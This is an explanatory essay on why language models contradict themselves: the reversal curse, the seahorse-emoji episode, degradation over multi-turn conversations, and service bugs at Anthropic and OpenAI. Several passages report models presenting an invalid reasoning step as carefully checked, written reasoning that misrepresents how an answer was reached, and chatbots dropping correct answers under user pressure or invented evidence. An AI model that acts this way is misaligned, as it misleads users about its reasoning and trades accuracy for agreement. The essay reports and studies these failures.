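Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the team trained models on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". When later given the description, a model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

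A model trained on a sentence that gives a name and then a film learns to predict the film from the name, but gets no practice at predicting the name from the film. This would explain why it can fail to retrieve the reversed statement. The failure becomes a contradiction only if the model goes on to deny that statement.

The training method makes a large difference. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model that learns partly by filling gaps in text, reached about 80% accuracy on one of the reversed tasks, while Llama scored 0%. Fine-tuning Llama differently raised its accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and got far better results on reversed questions.

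Golovneva and colleagues also explain that more data doesn't remove the problem because most facts are rare, however much text a model trains on. Later models can probably answer in both directions about famous people, because many texts describe them in both orders, and still fail with obscure people. A chatbot that searches the web can often look up the missing direction, so the curse matters less in such products than in tests of what a model has stored. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) continued the research on the curse.

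### Contradiction inside one reply

A model can also contradict itself within a single reply. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode off, for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. The model gave a = 3, b = 3 and c = 2 as a solution for n = 1, but its calculation used a = 3, b = 2 and c = 3, which do solve the equation. It then tried one example for n = 2, which failed, and ruled out every n from 2 upwards, saying it had done so "after careful examination of the constraints".

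The final answer, n = 1, was correct, but the last step of the solution was invalid. The model had presented that step as sound. When Arcuschin and colleagues showed the same model the step in a new conversation and asked if it was obviously invalid, it answered yes.

### The seahorse emoji

The best-known case of a chatbot contradicting itself within one reply concerns a seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist. According to SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025), a hobby project inspired by the episode, it began on 6 September 2025 with a post on X about ChatGPT's answer to a question about the emoji.

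Tangermann's *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire* collects replies to the question of whether a seahorse emoji exists. In one, ChatGPT answered yes, showed a tropical fish, and repeated that the emoji exists. It then presented a unicorn as the official seahorse, withdrew it, and offered a dragon. Another reply gave a unicorn as the "FINAL ACTUAL TRUE ANSWER". Claude Sonnet 4 showed a unicorn and a wave, withdrew both, and still maintained that the emoji exists. Google's AI Mode correctly answered that it doesn't.

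Theia Vogel, quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* (2025), suggests that models may at first say a seahorse emoji exists because they learned the error from the many people who make it. They may also have generalised from the many other sea creatures that have emojis. A proposal for a seahorse emoji failed in 2018.

The repeated corrections need a different explanation. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) quotes one from Brian Huang, which accounts for the first wrong emoji. The rest follows from the way models generate text:

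1. After writing that the emoji exists, the model has to produce it. Its internal values come to represent a combination of "seahorse" and "emoji".
2. The last step of the calculation compares those values with every token the model can output. A real emoji has a matching token or sequence of tokens. The seahorse has none, so the closest match wins, perhaps a fish or a horse.
3. The wrong emoji becomes part of the model's input. The text now promises a seahorse and shows a fish, and the likely continuation is a correction.
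4. The correction withdraws the fish but not the claim that a seahorse emoji exists, so the model tries again.

Vogel tested the idea with the logit lens, a technique that translates a model's intermediate values into the tokens they most resemble. The combination of seahorse and emoji appeared before the final step, which fits the explanation. But the technique requires access to a model's internal values, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT or Claude. It also only observes those values, and a stronger test would be to change them and check whether the corrections stop.

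Tangermann blames the models' tendency to please users. That could contribute to their first answering yes, though a person who asks if an emoji exists hasn't shown which answer they want. The missing token also explains why the wrong emojis were so often horses and sea creatures, which a tendency to please users doesn't.

Other missing information can cause a similar cycle. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists, such as every episode of *The Wire*, and the models often fell into repetition. By changing a small number of internal components, the researchers cut looping replies from 46 to 12 out of 384, on wordings and random seeds they hadn't used to choose the changes. When the two larger models had room for longer replies, however, the remaining failures tended to be what the paper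 calls "doom looping", in which the model generated thousands of tokens correcting itself about a fact that it couldn't recall and the edits couldn't supply.

### Does contradiction mean that a model has no stable beliefs?

Some researchers take contradictions as a sign that a model has no settled view on the subject and constructs each answer to fit the question. Others think the model may hold stable information that some questions don't elicit. "Belief" here need only mean information that a model uses consistently whenever it is relevant.

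Arcuschin and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against models having stable beliefs. When the order of two films in a comparison was swapped, models often gave a different release date for the same film, and the new date supported the same yes-or-no answer. Across models, a median of 52% of the contradictory answer pairs had different facts but the same argument, and another 18% had the same facts but different arguments.

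They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal values, and could partly predict whether it leaned towards yes or no before it had written any reasoning. In these cases, the reasoning seems to justify the answer more than produce it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that when a model's initial belief is weak, its written reasoning is more likely to misrepresent how it reached its answer.

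However, the same model can stop contradicting itself when only the amount of reasoning changes. GPT-5.4 initially failed half of the question families with several negations, which include questions about whether cats are mammals. With more reasoning, it passed 94% of them. Its stored knowledge of cats was the same both times, so it probably failed at first because it couldn't reliably keep track of the negations.

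The seahorse replies support the same conclusion if the proposed mechanism is right. In that case, the model falsely believed throughout that a seahorse emoji exists, and the contradictions arose because it could not output one.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a question may simply lead a model to recall different facts. Their results also depended on the quality of the questions. After they removed more ambiguous pairs, the range of rates fell from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%.

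Neither view covers all the cases. GPT-5.4 very likely had stable information about whether cats are mammals. Gemini had the facts it needed about the river, since it used them when the question was reversed. The changing film dates are better evidence that a model lacks a settled answer. So are o1-mini's forecasts, since a model can't have memorized what will happen next year.

Researchers can partly separate these explanations by repeating each question. If the answers vary when the wording stays the same, the model may have no settled answer, or a settled but uncertain one. If each wording gets its own steady answer, the wording is influencing the answer. Gemini's 99% and 63% show both effects, because its answer to the second question varied a good deal but still leaned the wrong way.

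### Can models be made more consistent?

In Gu and Chen's test, asking GPT-5.4 mini for step-by-step reasoning raised its score only from 60.3% to 61.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Setting its reasoning effort to high raised the score to 85.4%. However, GPT-5.4's trouble with "all" and "some" shows that high reasoning effort can also introduce new failures.

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, a system that asks a model for forecasts on several linked questions and replaces them with the nearest set that obeys the rules of probability. Given 70% for rain and 50% for no rain, it would return about 60% and 40%. The system can repeat the process on its own results, but each round requires many more calls to the model.

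With GPT-4o mini, the method made forecasts more consistent on the rules it enforced. It didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other rules. This is some evidence against the idea that the original forecasts were noisy readings of one underlying estimate, since combining several readings should have brought the forecasts closer to that estimate.

Training on linked questions looks more promising, but most results so far don't directly measure contradictions. Arcuschin and colleagues cite work by Chua and colleagues, who trained a model to be consistent despite one kind of bias and found that the benefit carried over to eight others. They also cite Hase and Potts, whose training with inverted questions raised monitoring accuracy by 35 percentage points. Both projects aimed to make a model's written reasoning a better guide to its behaviour, so neither measured how much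 less often a model would contradict itself. Arcuschin and colleagues propose penalising a model during training when it gives the same answer to a comparison asked both ways, but they haven't tested this.

A model trained only for consistency could learn to pass the checks without becoming more useful. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster passes the negation and paraphrase checks if it always answers 50%. A model that always answers "Cannot be determined" would never contradict itself about rivers or films either. Developers who train for consistency also need to measure accuracy and how often the model declines to answer.

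## Do models stay consistent through a long conversation?

In an ordinary conversation, people ask for something, read the reply, add a detail they had left out, and object if the answer looks wrong. Each reply depends on everything already in the conversation, including the model's own earlier replies, so an early mistake can affect everything after it.

### One message or several

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when people reveal a request bit by bit. They took about 600 complete requests from existing tests and split each one into pieces. One request was a school mathematics problem. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get 60. The split version had five messages:

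1. How long will it be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 in total.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

GPT-4o mini played the user. It chose which piece to reveal next and worded it to fit the conversation, revealing at most one piece per message. The conversation ended when the model under test answered correctly or the pieces ran out.

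Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, issuing commands to other software, solving mathematics problems, writing captions for tables, and summarising about twenty documents. They gave each model every request ten times in its original form, ten times as a list of all the pieces in one message, and ten times piece by piece, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

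The list served as a control. If splitting the requests had lost information, models would have done badly on the list too, but they scored 95% as well as on the originals. When the pieces came one at a time, scores fell by an average of 39%, and every model did worse on every task. These are the scores out of 100 for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test:

| Task | Original request | List in one message | Piece by piece |
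|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Software commands | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Long conversations don't always make models perform worse. In a seventh task, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini translated a German document about as well when it arrived two sentences at a time as when they got it all at once. A new sentence rarely changes the translation of the earlier ones, whereas a new fact about Jay's snowballs changes the answer.

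### Ability or reliability?

A lower average could mean that a model can no longer do a task, or that it does the task well on some runs and badly on others. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues compared the ten scores for each request. They called the 90th percentile the model's "aptitude", and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles its "unreliability".

Laban and colleagues found that when requests came in pieces instead of a single message, average aptitude fell from about 76 to 65, while average unreliability rose from about 24 to 50. They concluded that the models had lost some ability and a great deal of reliability. Stronger models were more reliable than weaker ones when they received the whole request at once, but all 15 models were about equally unreliable when it came in pieces.

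The paper's definition of aptitude makes the loss of ability look small. In four of the six tasks, an answer scores either 100 or 0. A model that solves a problem on all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it then solves the problem on only two of ten runs, its aptitude is still 100 but its unreliability rises to 100, so the whole decline counts as lost reliability. This is a fair measure of what a model can do at its best, but someone who has the conversation only once would care more about the average.

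### How an early guess survives

The snowball problem shows how a conversation can go wrong. Suppose a model answers the first message immediately. The message contains no numbers, so the model assumes that Jay needs 100 snowballs and makes 10 an hour, and it answers 10 hours.

- The third message gives the real speed, 20 an hour. The model corrects that number and now answers 5 hours.
- The fourth message gives the real target, 60, which contradicts the guess of 100. The model acknowledges the message but keeps 100 in its calculation.
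- The fifth message adds the melting. Jay loses 8 snowballs an hour, so his pile grows by 12. The right answer is 60/12, or 5 hours, but the model calculates 100/12 and answers 8 hours and 20 minutes.

By then the model's replies have used the number 100 several times, and the user has mentioned 60 once. Both numbers are still in the input, because nothing deletes the one the user overruled.

Laban and colleagues give a real example in which Llama-3.1-8B had to calculate a total number of calories. In its first reply, the model described four pastries unrelated to the problem. It correctly interpreted the facts that came later but kept updating the details it had made up. The correct total was 85,000 calories, but the model's final figure covered only the mini blueberry muffins, which were half of the calculation.

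Models that answered early generally did worse. On the programming and mathematics tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and some problems may both lead models to answer early and be harder to solve. But the finished programs also contained signs of leftover guesses. Even among correct programs, those written from a request given in pieces were 27% longer than those written from a complete request.

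The reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the other models. Their replies were longer, which left more room for assumptions. DeepSeek-R1 also tended to guess when Fan and colleagues removed a necessary number from a mathematics problem. In a conversation, the user may supply the missing number in the next message, but by then the guess is already part of the model's input.

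### Newer models and real users

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards. The average loss was 33%, down from 39%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Provenance Brief's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (2026) names GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 among the newer models, though their developers have since released stronger ones.

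The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The Decoder says the 33% loss is relative to the list in one message, while the 39% loss is relative to the original request. Measured against the list, the earlier loss would be about 36%.

The main weakness of the experiment is its simulated user, which never changed its mind and always supplied every necessary fact by the end. Laban and colleagues argue that their figures are probably too low because real conversations are messier. They also point out that the scoring favoured the split requests, because a model could attempt an answer after every message and got credit for its best one.

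However, real people can also be more helpful than the simulated user, whose job was to reveal the next fact. A person who saw four irrelevant pastries would probably say they were irrelevant. Measuring how often people do this, and how well models respond, would require a study with real users. The 39% is best read as the result of a stress test, which is how Laban and colleagues describe the experiment.

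In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute that models lose any ability. They attribute the problem to a breakdown in communication, in which the model misjudges what the user wants. The control partly supports them, since the same models succeeded when they got the same pieces in one message. But a good assistant also has to be able to recognise that a request is incomplete and ask for the rest or wait for it.

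### Answers that change when the user objects

In the split requests, models kept answers they should have dropped. They can also abandon a correct answer when a user objects. A reply such as "No, that's wrong" becomes part of the input and can change the next answer even if it contains no evidence.

Researchers at the University of Arizona tested seven models in long conversations, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They published the results in *Scientific Reports*, and *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (University of Arizona News) summarises them. When a conversation contained repeated false statements, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven models were more easily misled on obscure topics.

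Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, a pattern the researchers call "reverberation", so the answer a person gets depends on when they stop asking. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable when the user became increasingly argumentative, but that ranking means little because it was mostly due to sarcastic replies that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably.

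Four of the models, including DeepSeek-R1, corrected their errors every time they got a second chance. A model that changed its answer after every objection would do the same, but it would also abandon all its correct answers. To tell whether a model is reconsidering or just giving way, researchers need to know both how often it corrects errors and how often it abandons correct answers.

All seven models are now old, but a test of newer versions found similar differences. In Stuff (2026), researchers describe pressing chatbots to accept falsehoods about films and novels. Claude resisted best, followed fairly closely by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind. The researchers don't know why some systems resist better than others.

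### The UNESCO climate test

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a report on chatbots and climate information at the COP31 climate conference. *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (Kitson, 2026) reports that models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly. In one experiment, the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models.

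*I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes what happened when users disagreed with models, posed as experts, or argued from made-up evidence. All 15 models abandoned a significant share of their correct answers, usually at the first objection. A lack of knowledge can't explain these changes, because the models had first answered correctly.

All 15 models gave way, but Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) points out that some may have been weaker than others, and that none necessarily changed every answer. A model would count as giving way whether it dropped a fifth of its answers or nearly all of them. Illingworth notes that the report names only two of the 15 models and doesn't break down results by model, so readers can't look up the chatbot they use.

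Illingworth therefore ran a similar test on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with three false claims and the same three kinds of pressure. Only ChatGPT gave way, after Illingworth claimed to be a scientist. Nine conversations per chatbot are too few to rank them, but the result suggests that some current products give way less easily than the headline about all 15 models implies.

### When should a model change its answer?

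A correction is justified when the conversation contains a new reason for it, such as a reliable source, a mistake in the calculation or a detail the person had left out. In the snowball problem, Jay's goal of 60 is a good reason to drop a guess of 100. "I don't think that's right" contains no such reason, and saying it three times adds almost no evidence.

An objection can still be useful evidence that an answer is wrong. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and people object to 60% of its wrong answers but only 5% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they would object to 60 wrong ones and 45 right ones, so more than half of the objections would be justified. The chatbot should recheck its answer when someone objects. If the check supports the original answer, it should keep that answer and explain why.

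The three kinds of pressure in the UNESCO test differ in how good a reason they give a chatbot to change its answer. Plain disagreement about well-established science is a poor reason, and a claim to be an expert is only slightly better because the chatbot can't verify it. Made-up evidence is the hardest case because a model without web search may be unable to tell an invented study from a real one published after its training. A sensible reply would say what the evidence would imply if genuine, without treating it as established.

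### Instructions that fade

A model can also lose track of an earlier message that nobody has contradicted. In the summary task, Laban and colleagues told the models to write no more than 300 words. The models mostly kept to the limit when they got everything in one message, but often exceeded it when the documents arrived over several messages. The researchers had to shorten the long summaries before scoring them.

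They measured a related effect by looking at which documents the summaries cited. Each message contained new documents, and the model updated its summary after each message. After two messages, 48% of the citations were to documents from the first message and 49% to documents from the second. After eight messages, 20% were to documents from the latest message, compared with 8% for the second and third messages. An even split would have given each message about 12%.

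The researchers had assigned documents to messages at random, so the later documents weren't simply more relevant. The whole task took fewer than 20,000 tokens, so the conversations hadn't become too long for the models either. The effect was generally weaker in stronger models.

Models cited documents from the first message more than those from the middle, so the time since a message was sent doesn't fully explain the pattern. A model may be more likely to fail to follow a condition that someone adds in the third of eight messages than one they gave at the start. The 300-word limit probably lost its effect for another reason as well. Once a model has written one summary that is too long, that summary becomes part of the input and an example for the next one.

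### How much of the loss can be recovered?

Laban and colleagues tried several remedies on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, using the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers. The percentages in brackets are the share of the loss that each remedy recovered:

| Condition | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original request in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Piece by piece, no remedy | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| System prompt warns that details may be missing | not tested | 60.2 (3%) |
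| Every message repeats all earlier pieces | 61.8 (31%) | 65.3 (18%) |
| A final message restates the whole request | 66.5 (44%) | 76.6 (52%) |
| New conversation with all pieces in one list | 84.4 (93%) | 90.9 (94%) |

Starting a new conversation worked 14 to 18 points better than restating the request in the old one, although the model got the same list of facts either way. In the old conversation, the final message even told the model that its earlier answers were wrong. The gap must therefore come mostly from the earlier messages, which still contained those wrong answers.

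Repeating everything in every message is easier to automate, because a developer can't know in advance which message will be the last. Laban and colleagues estimate that it recovers 15% to 20% of the loss. That estimate fits the scores for GPT-4o but is too low for GPT-4o mini.

Reducing randomness didn't solve the problem either. Lowering the temperature to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 when the whole request came in one message. When the request came in pieces, unreliability stayed at about 30, even with the simulated user also at temperature 0. Small differences between early replies still build up over several messages.

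Laban and colleagues advise people whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the chatbot to consolidate everything they have told it, and then to paste the result into a new conversation. However, the 93% and 94% figures come from accurate lists. If the chatbot's summary includes one of its own guesses, such as the 100 snowballs, the new conversation will start with the same mistake, so the summary is worth reading first.

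Software can do some of this automatically. Liu and colleagues place a "Mediator" between the user and the model. It uses past conversations to rewrite vague messages as explicit instructions. They report that this significantly reduces the loss in a range of models.

Training can reduce it too. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained models to keep a short, regularly updated memory instead of relying on the growing conversation. The training used only mathematics problems split into pieces, but the models also improved on harder mathematics and on questions about long texts. They did better than models without this training even when both could read the full conversation, so the benefit didn't come only from having less to read.

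*Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to wait until they had enough information and then answer as they would have answered the complete request. It describes the loss from incomplete requests as "largely closeable" by this method. The result held across five models, but the test sets contain only about 100 requests per task, so it is hard to say exactly how much of the loss the training recovered.

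## When is the service around the model at fault?

A model can lose track of earlier messages in a long conversation, but the software that runs it can also delete part of the conversation. For about two weeks in spring 2026, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. Users found Claude forgetful and repetitive, although its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, had not changed.

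Anthropic and OpenAI have both described faults in the service around their models. Many began with a change meant to make the service faster or cheaper to run, and users often noticed them before the company found them in its own tests.

### ChatGPT's nonsense in February 2024

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to produce sequences of words that made no sense. OpenAI (2024) traced the problem to a change intended to improve the user experience. Each token has a number. On certain configurations of graphics chips, the kernels that do the model's arithmetic returned wrong results, and the model chose slightly wrong numbers. Neighbouring numbers can stand for unrelated words, so a small error can produce a completely wrong word, which can then disrupt the rest of the reply.

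The rounding differences that make replies vary at temperature 0 have much milder effects than this bug, since either of two nearly tied tokens usually makes sense. OpenAI rolled out a fix, but its short explanation doesn't cover how many people got nonsense or why testing hadn't caught the bug.

### Anthropic's three bugs of 2025

In August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three separate bugs, which overlapped at the end of the month. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that developers saw using this mix of chips as a challenge in itself. A bug in the software for Google's chips can spoil replies to requests sent to those chips without affecting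 requests sent to NVIDIA chips.

The longest-lasting bug sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set up some servers for long inputs of up to a million tokens. From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to those servers by mistake. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests between servers, and the share rose. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it reached 16%.

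Some people got far more than their share of bad replies because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. Suppose 1,000 people each send 20 messages in one conversation, and 16% of all messages go to the wrong server. If each message were routed independently, about 970 people would have at least one misrouted. If every conversation stayed on its first server, 160 people would have all their messages misrouted and the other 840 would have none misrouted. Anthropic reports that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one misrouted message. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform.

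Anthropic didn't explain why these servers gave worse answers to short requests. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, guesses that the servers ran a version of the model with different training. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) suspects that the servers saved memory by compressing or discarding some of the stored input. If Kellogg is right, the affected users got a different model, so this bug isn't an example of a model giving worse answers with unchanged weights.

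The other two bugs are clearer examples. On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty configuration on its servers that used Google's chips. An optimisation meant to speed up generation then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never have appeared there. Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the middle of replies to English prompts, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

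The remaining bug affected the search for the most probable tokens, from which the software draws one. Anthropic used an approximate search because it is faster than an exact search through the whole vocabulary. An error in the compiler, which translates developers' code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this approximate search return completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

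If the software loses the most probable token, an unlikely reply can become much more likely. Suppose the hotel's chatbot has written "Dogs are", and the model gives "welcome" a probability of 90%, "allowed" 8% and "banned" 2%. If the search misses "welcome", the software draws from the other two, and the chance of "banned" rises from 2% to 20%.

Anthropic had seen a related problem in December 2024, when its software occasionally dropped the most probable token, and had added a workaround. The compiler was running some steps at higher numerical precision than others, so two steps could identify different tokens as the most probable. In August 2025, Anthropic corrected this mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the fault in the approximate search. That fault was hard to diagnose because it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as which operations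 had run beforehand and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to an exact search, which is slightly less efficient.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the bugs

Before releasing a change, Anthropic runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tries the change on a small group. These steps did not catch the bugs in time. Anthropic says one reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a corrupted token does not necessarily make the final answer wrong.

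A fault that affects few requests barely changes the average success rate. Suppose Claude normally succeeds on 90% of tasks, but on only 60% when the software misroutes the request. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average falls to 89.76%, and engineers would have to grade about 140,000 requests to clearly distinguish that drop from chance. If 16% are misrouted, it falls to 85.2%, and about 350 requests would be enough. A benchmark that sends its questions straight to a correctly configured server would miss the misrouting however many questions it had.

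Privacy rules slowed the search by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the live service.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints about another decline in quality to three changes in the software around the model. The changes also affected two related products, but not Anthropic's API.

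On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen, and the extra reasoning used up customers' allowances. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. They could switch back to high effort, and Anthropic added notices to make the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

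On 26 March, Anthropic introduced the change that made Claude forgetful. Claude normally receives its own earlier reasoning on every turn, so it can see why it made each edit to the code. Anthropic caches recently processed input to make the next request cheaper, and clears the cache after a period of inactivity. After a break of more than an hour, the servers had to reprocess the whole history, so Anthropic decided to save money by deleting the old reasoning at that point. The software was supposed to do this once per break, but a bug made it delete old reasoning on every later turn too, keeping only the latest block.

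Suppose a programmer asks Claude to speed up a hotel's booking system and then goes to lunch. After lunch, Claude works out that it must leave one database table alone because the invoicing software reads it. The bug soon erases that reasoning, and Claude may work it out again or change the table. If the programmer sends a message while Claude is using a tool, Claude loses even the reasoning behind its current step.

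The bug also undid the saving that the change was meant to make. Because the software kept removing reasoning from the history, later requests no longer matched the cache, and the servers had to process more of the input again. Anthropic believes this is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than they expected. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

Anthropic added the word limit to Claude Code's system prompt on 16 April, when it released Claude Opus 4.7, a model that tends to write at length. The prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final response, unless the task needed more. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

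The drop Anthropic reported is modest evidence about the size of the effect. On a test of 500 tasks with a success rate of 80%, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points from chance alone. Chance is a less likely explanation when both models show the same drop, but Anthropic didn't name the evaluation or say how many tasks it had. Anthropic also says that the limit caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt.

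Anthropic's tests had shown the effect of lower reasoning effort, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. The word limit had passed several weeks of internal testing because the original evaluations were too narrow to reveal the drop.

The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so short tests missed it. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later gave two of its models the faulty code to review, along with the other code needed to understand it, Opus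 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't.

The timing made the complaints harder to interpret. Two of the changes were active together from 26 March to 7 April, and none was active between 10 and 16 April. Each change affected different users, so together they looked like a general, erratic decline.

Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the same version as customers and that it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. It also promised to gradually introduce any change that might make Claude less capable. Its earlier plan for continuous checks on the live service hadn't prevented these problems. Checks made through the API wouldn't have found them, because they arose in Claude Code itself.

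### OpenAI's incidents of 2026

On 14 August 2026, OpenAI warned that requests to GPT-5.6 Terra might intermittently return incomplete or malformed replies, or replies with unexpected content. Pulsetic's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) reproduces the notice, in which OpenAI rated the incident as minor. The incident lasted about ten hours and affected both ChatGPT and the API, according to IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026). The notice gave no cause, so an outsider can't tell whether the model stopped too early or the software around it lost text it had produced.

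OpenAI disclosed even less at the start of a later incident. In the first notice of *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), from 27 October, OpenAI reported only a "potential issue" with three parts of the API. Developers couldn't tell from this whether to expect slow, broken or wrong replies.

A longer series of complaints came from people who had paid for one model and seemed to get answers from another. LyraHalewick reported in *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days* that an export of their ChatGPT conversations listed GPT-5.4 Thinking for every reply, although they had selected GPT-5.5 Thinking. The problem began on 29 April and lasted about two weeks. A second user reported it too, and both then found that it had stopped. Nobody from OpenAI explained the cause in the thread.

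Subscribers made similar complaints after the release of GPT-5.6, this time about being switched to a much smaller model. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, they posted records of the traffic between their browsers and ChatGPT's servers. The records listed the requested model as GPT-5.6 Pro and the "resolved" model as GPT-5.5-mini. The interface still showed the model they had chosen, with no notice of a usage limit. One subscriber had first reported the problem to OpenAI on 10 July. Another had spent $500 in a month, paying for several subscriptions in the hope of getting round it.

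A subscriber reported in *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?* that in late August OpenAI acknowledged and fixed a fault that had unintentionally moved about 3% of Pro and Thinking turns to GPT-5.5-mini. In its final reply in the *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* thread, OpenAI said that it had "worked on improving this behaviour" but gave no number. One user reported in *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* that the selected model had returned on 26 August.

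A fault that affected 3% of turns at random wouldn't explain the complaints. Someone who sent 50 messages would get one or two replies from the smaller model, but many of the people who complained got that model almost every time, for days or weeks. Either the fault mostly affected certain accounts or some of these people were under a different restriction.

### Fault or deliberate limit?

OpenAI does restrict access on purpose. Its *Troubleshooting model feature access* gives reasons that include a model at full capacity, a usage limit, a suspected breach of the terms of service and a recent change of subscription. Suspicious activity, such as repeated failed logins, "may prompt a temporary downgrade". In the forum thread, OpenAI added that account activity can lead to restrictions even on a paid plan, and that access returns automatically once the activity stops. It said that it couldn't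 give details of its checks and that such restrictions wouldn't stop completely.

The unintended switching and the deliberate limits therefore have different causes and need different remedies, but users can't easily tell them apart. In *Why is ChatGPT Pro temporarily limited on my account?*, the Pro option was greyed out and carried a notice. But in *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, ChatGPT silently switched a user to GPT-5.5-mini for about four days before showing a banner about suspicious activity. The user denied sharing the account, and the same silent switch happened on a new one.

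OpenAI has a reasonable case for keeping its security checks secret, since the details would help people evade them, but that doesn't justify displaying the wrong model's name. A company can tell customers which model answered without explaining how it chose that model. Some users suspected that OpenAI was diverting computing power to new models, but their posts contain no evidence of that motive.

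### Detection and disclosure

| Incident | When | How it came to light | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | User complaints | Corrected the routing |
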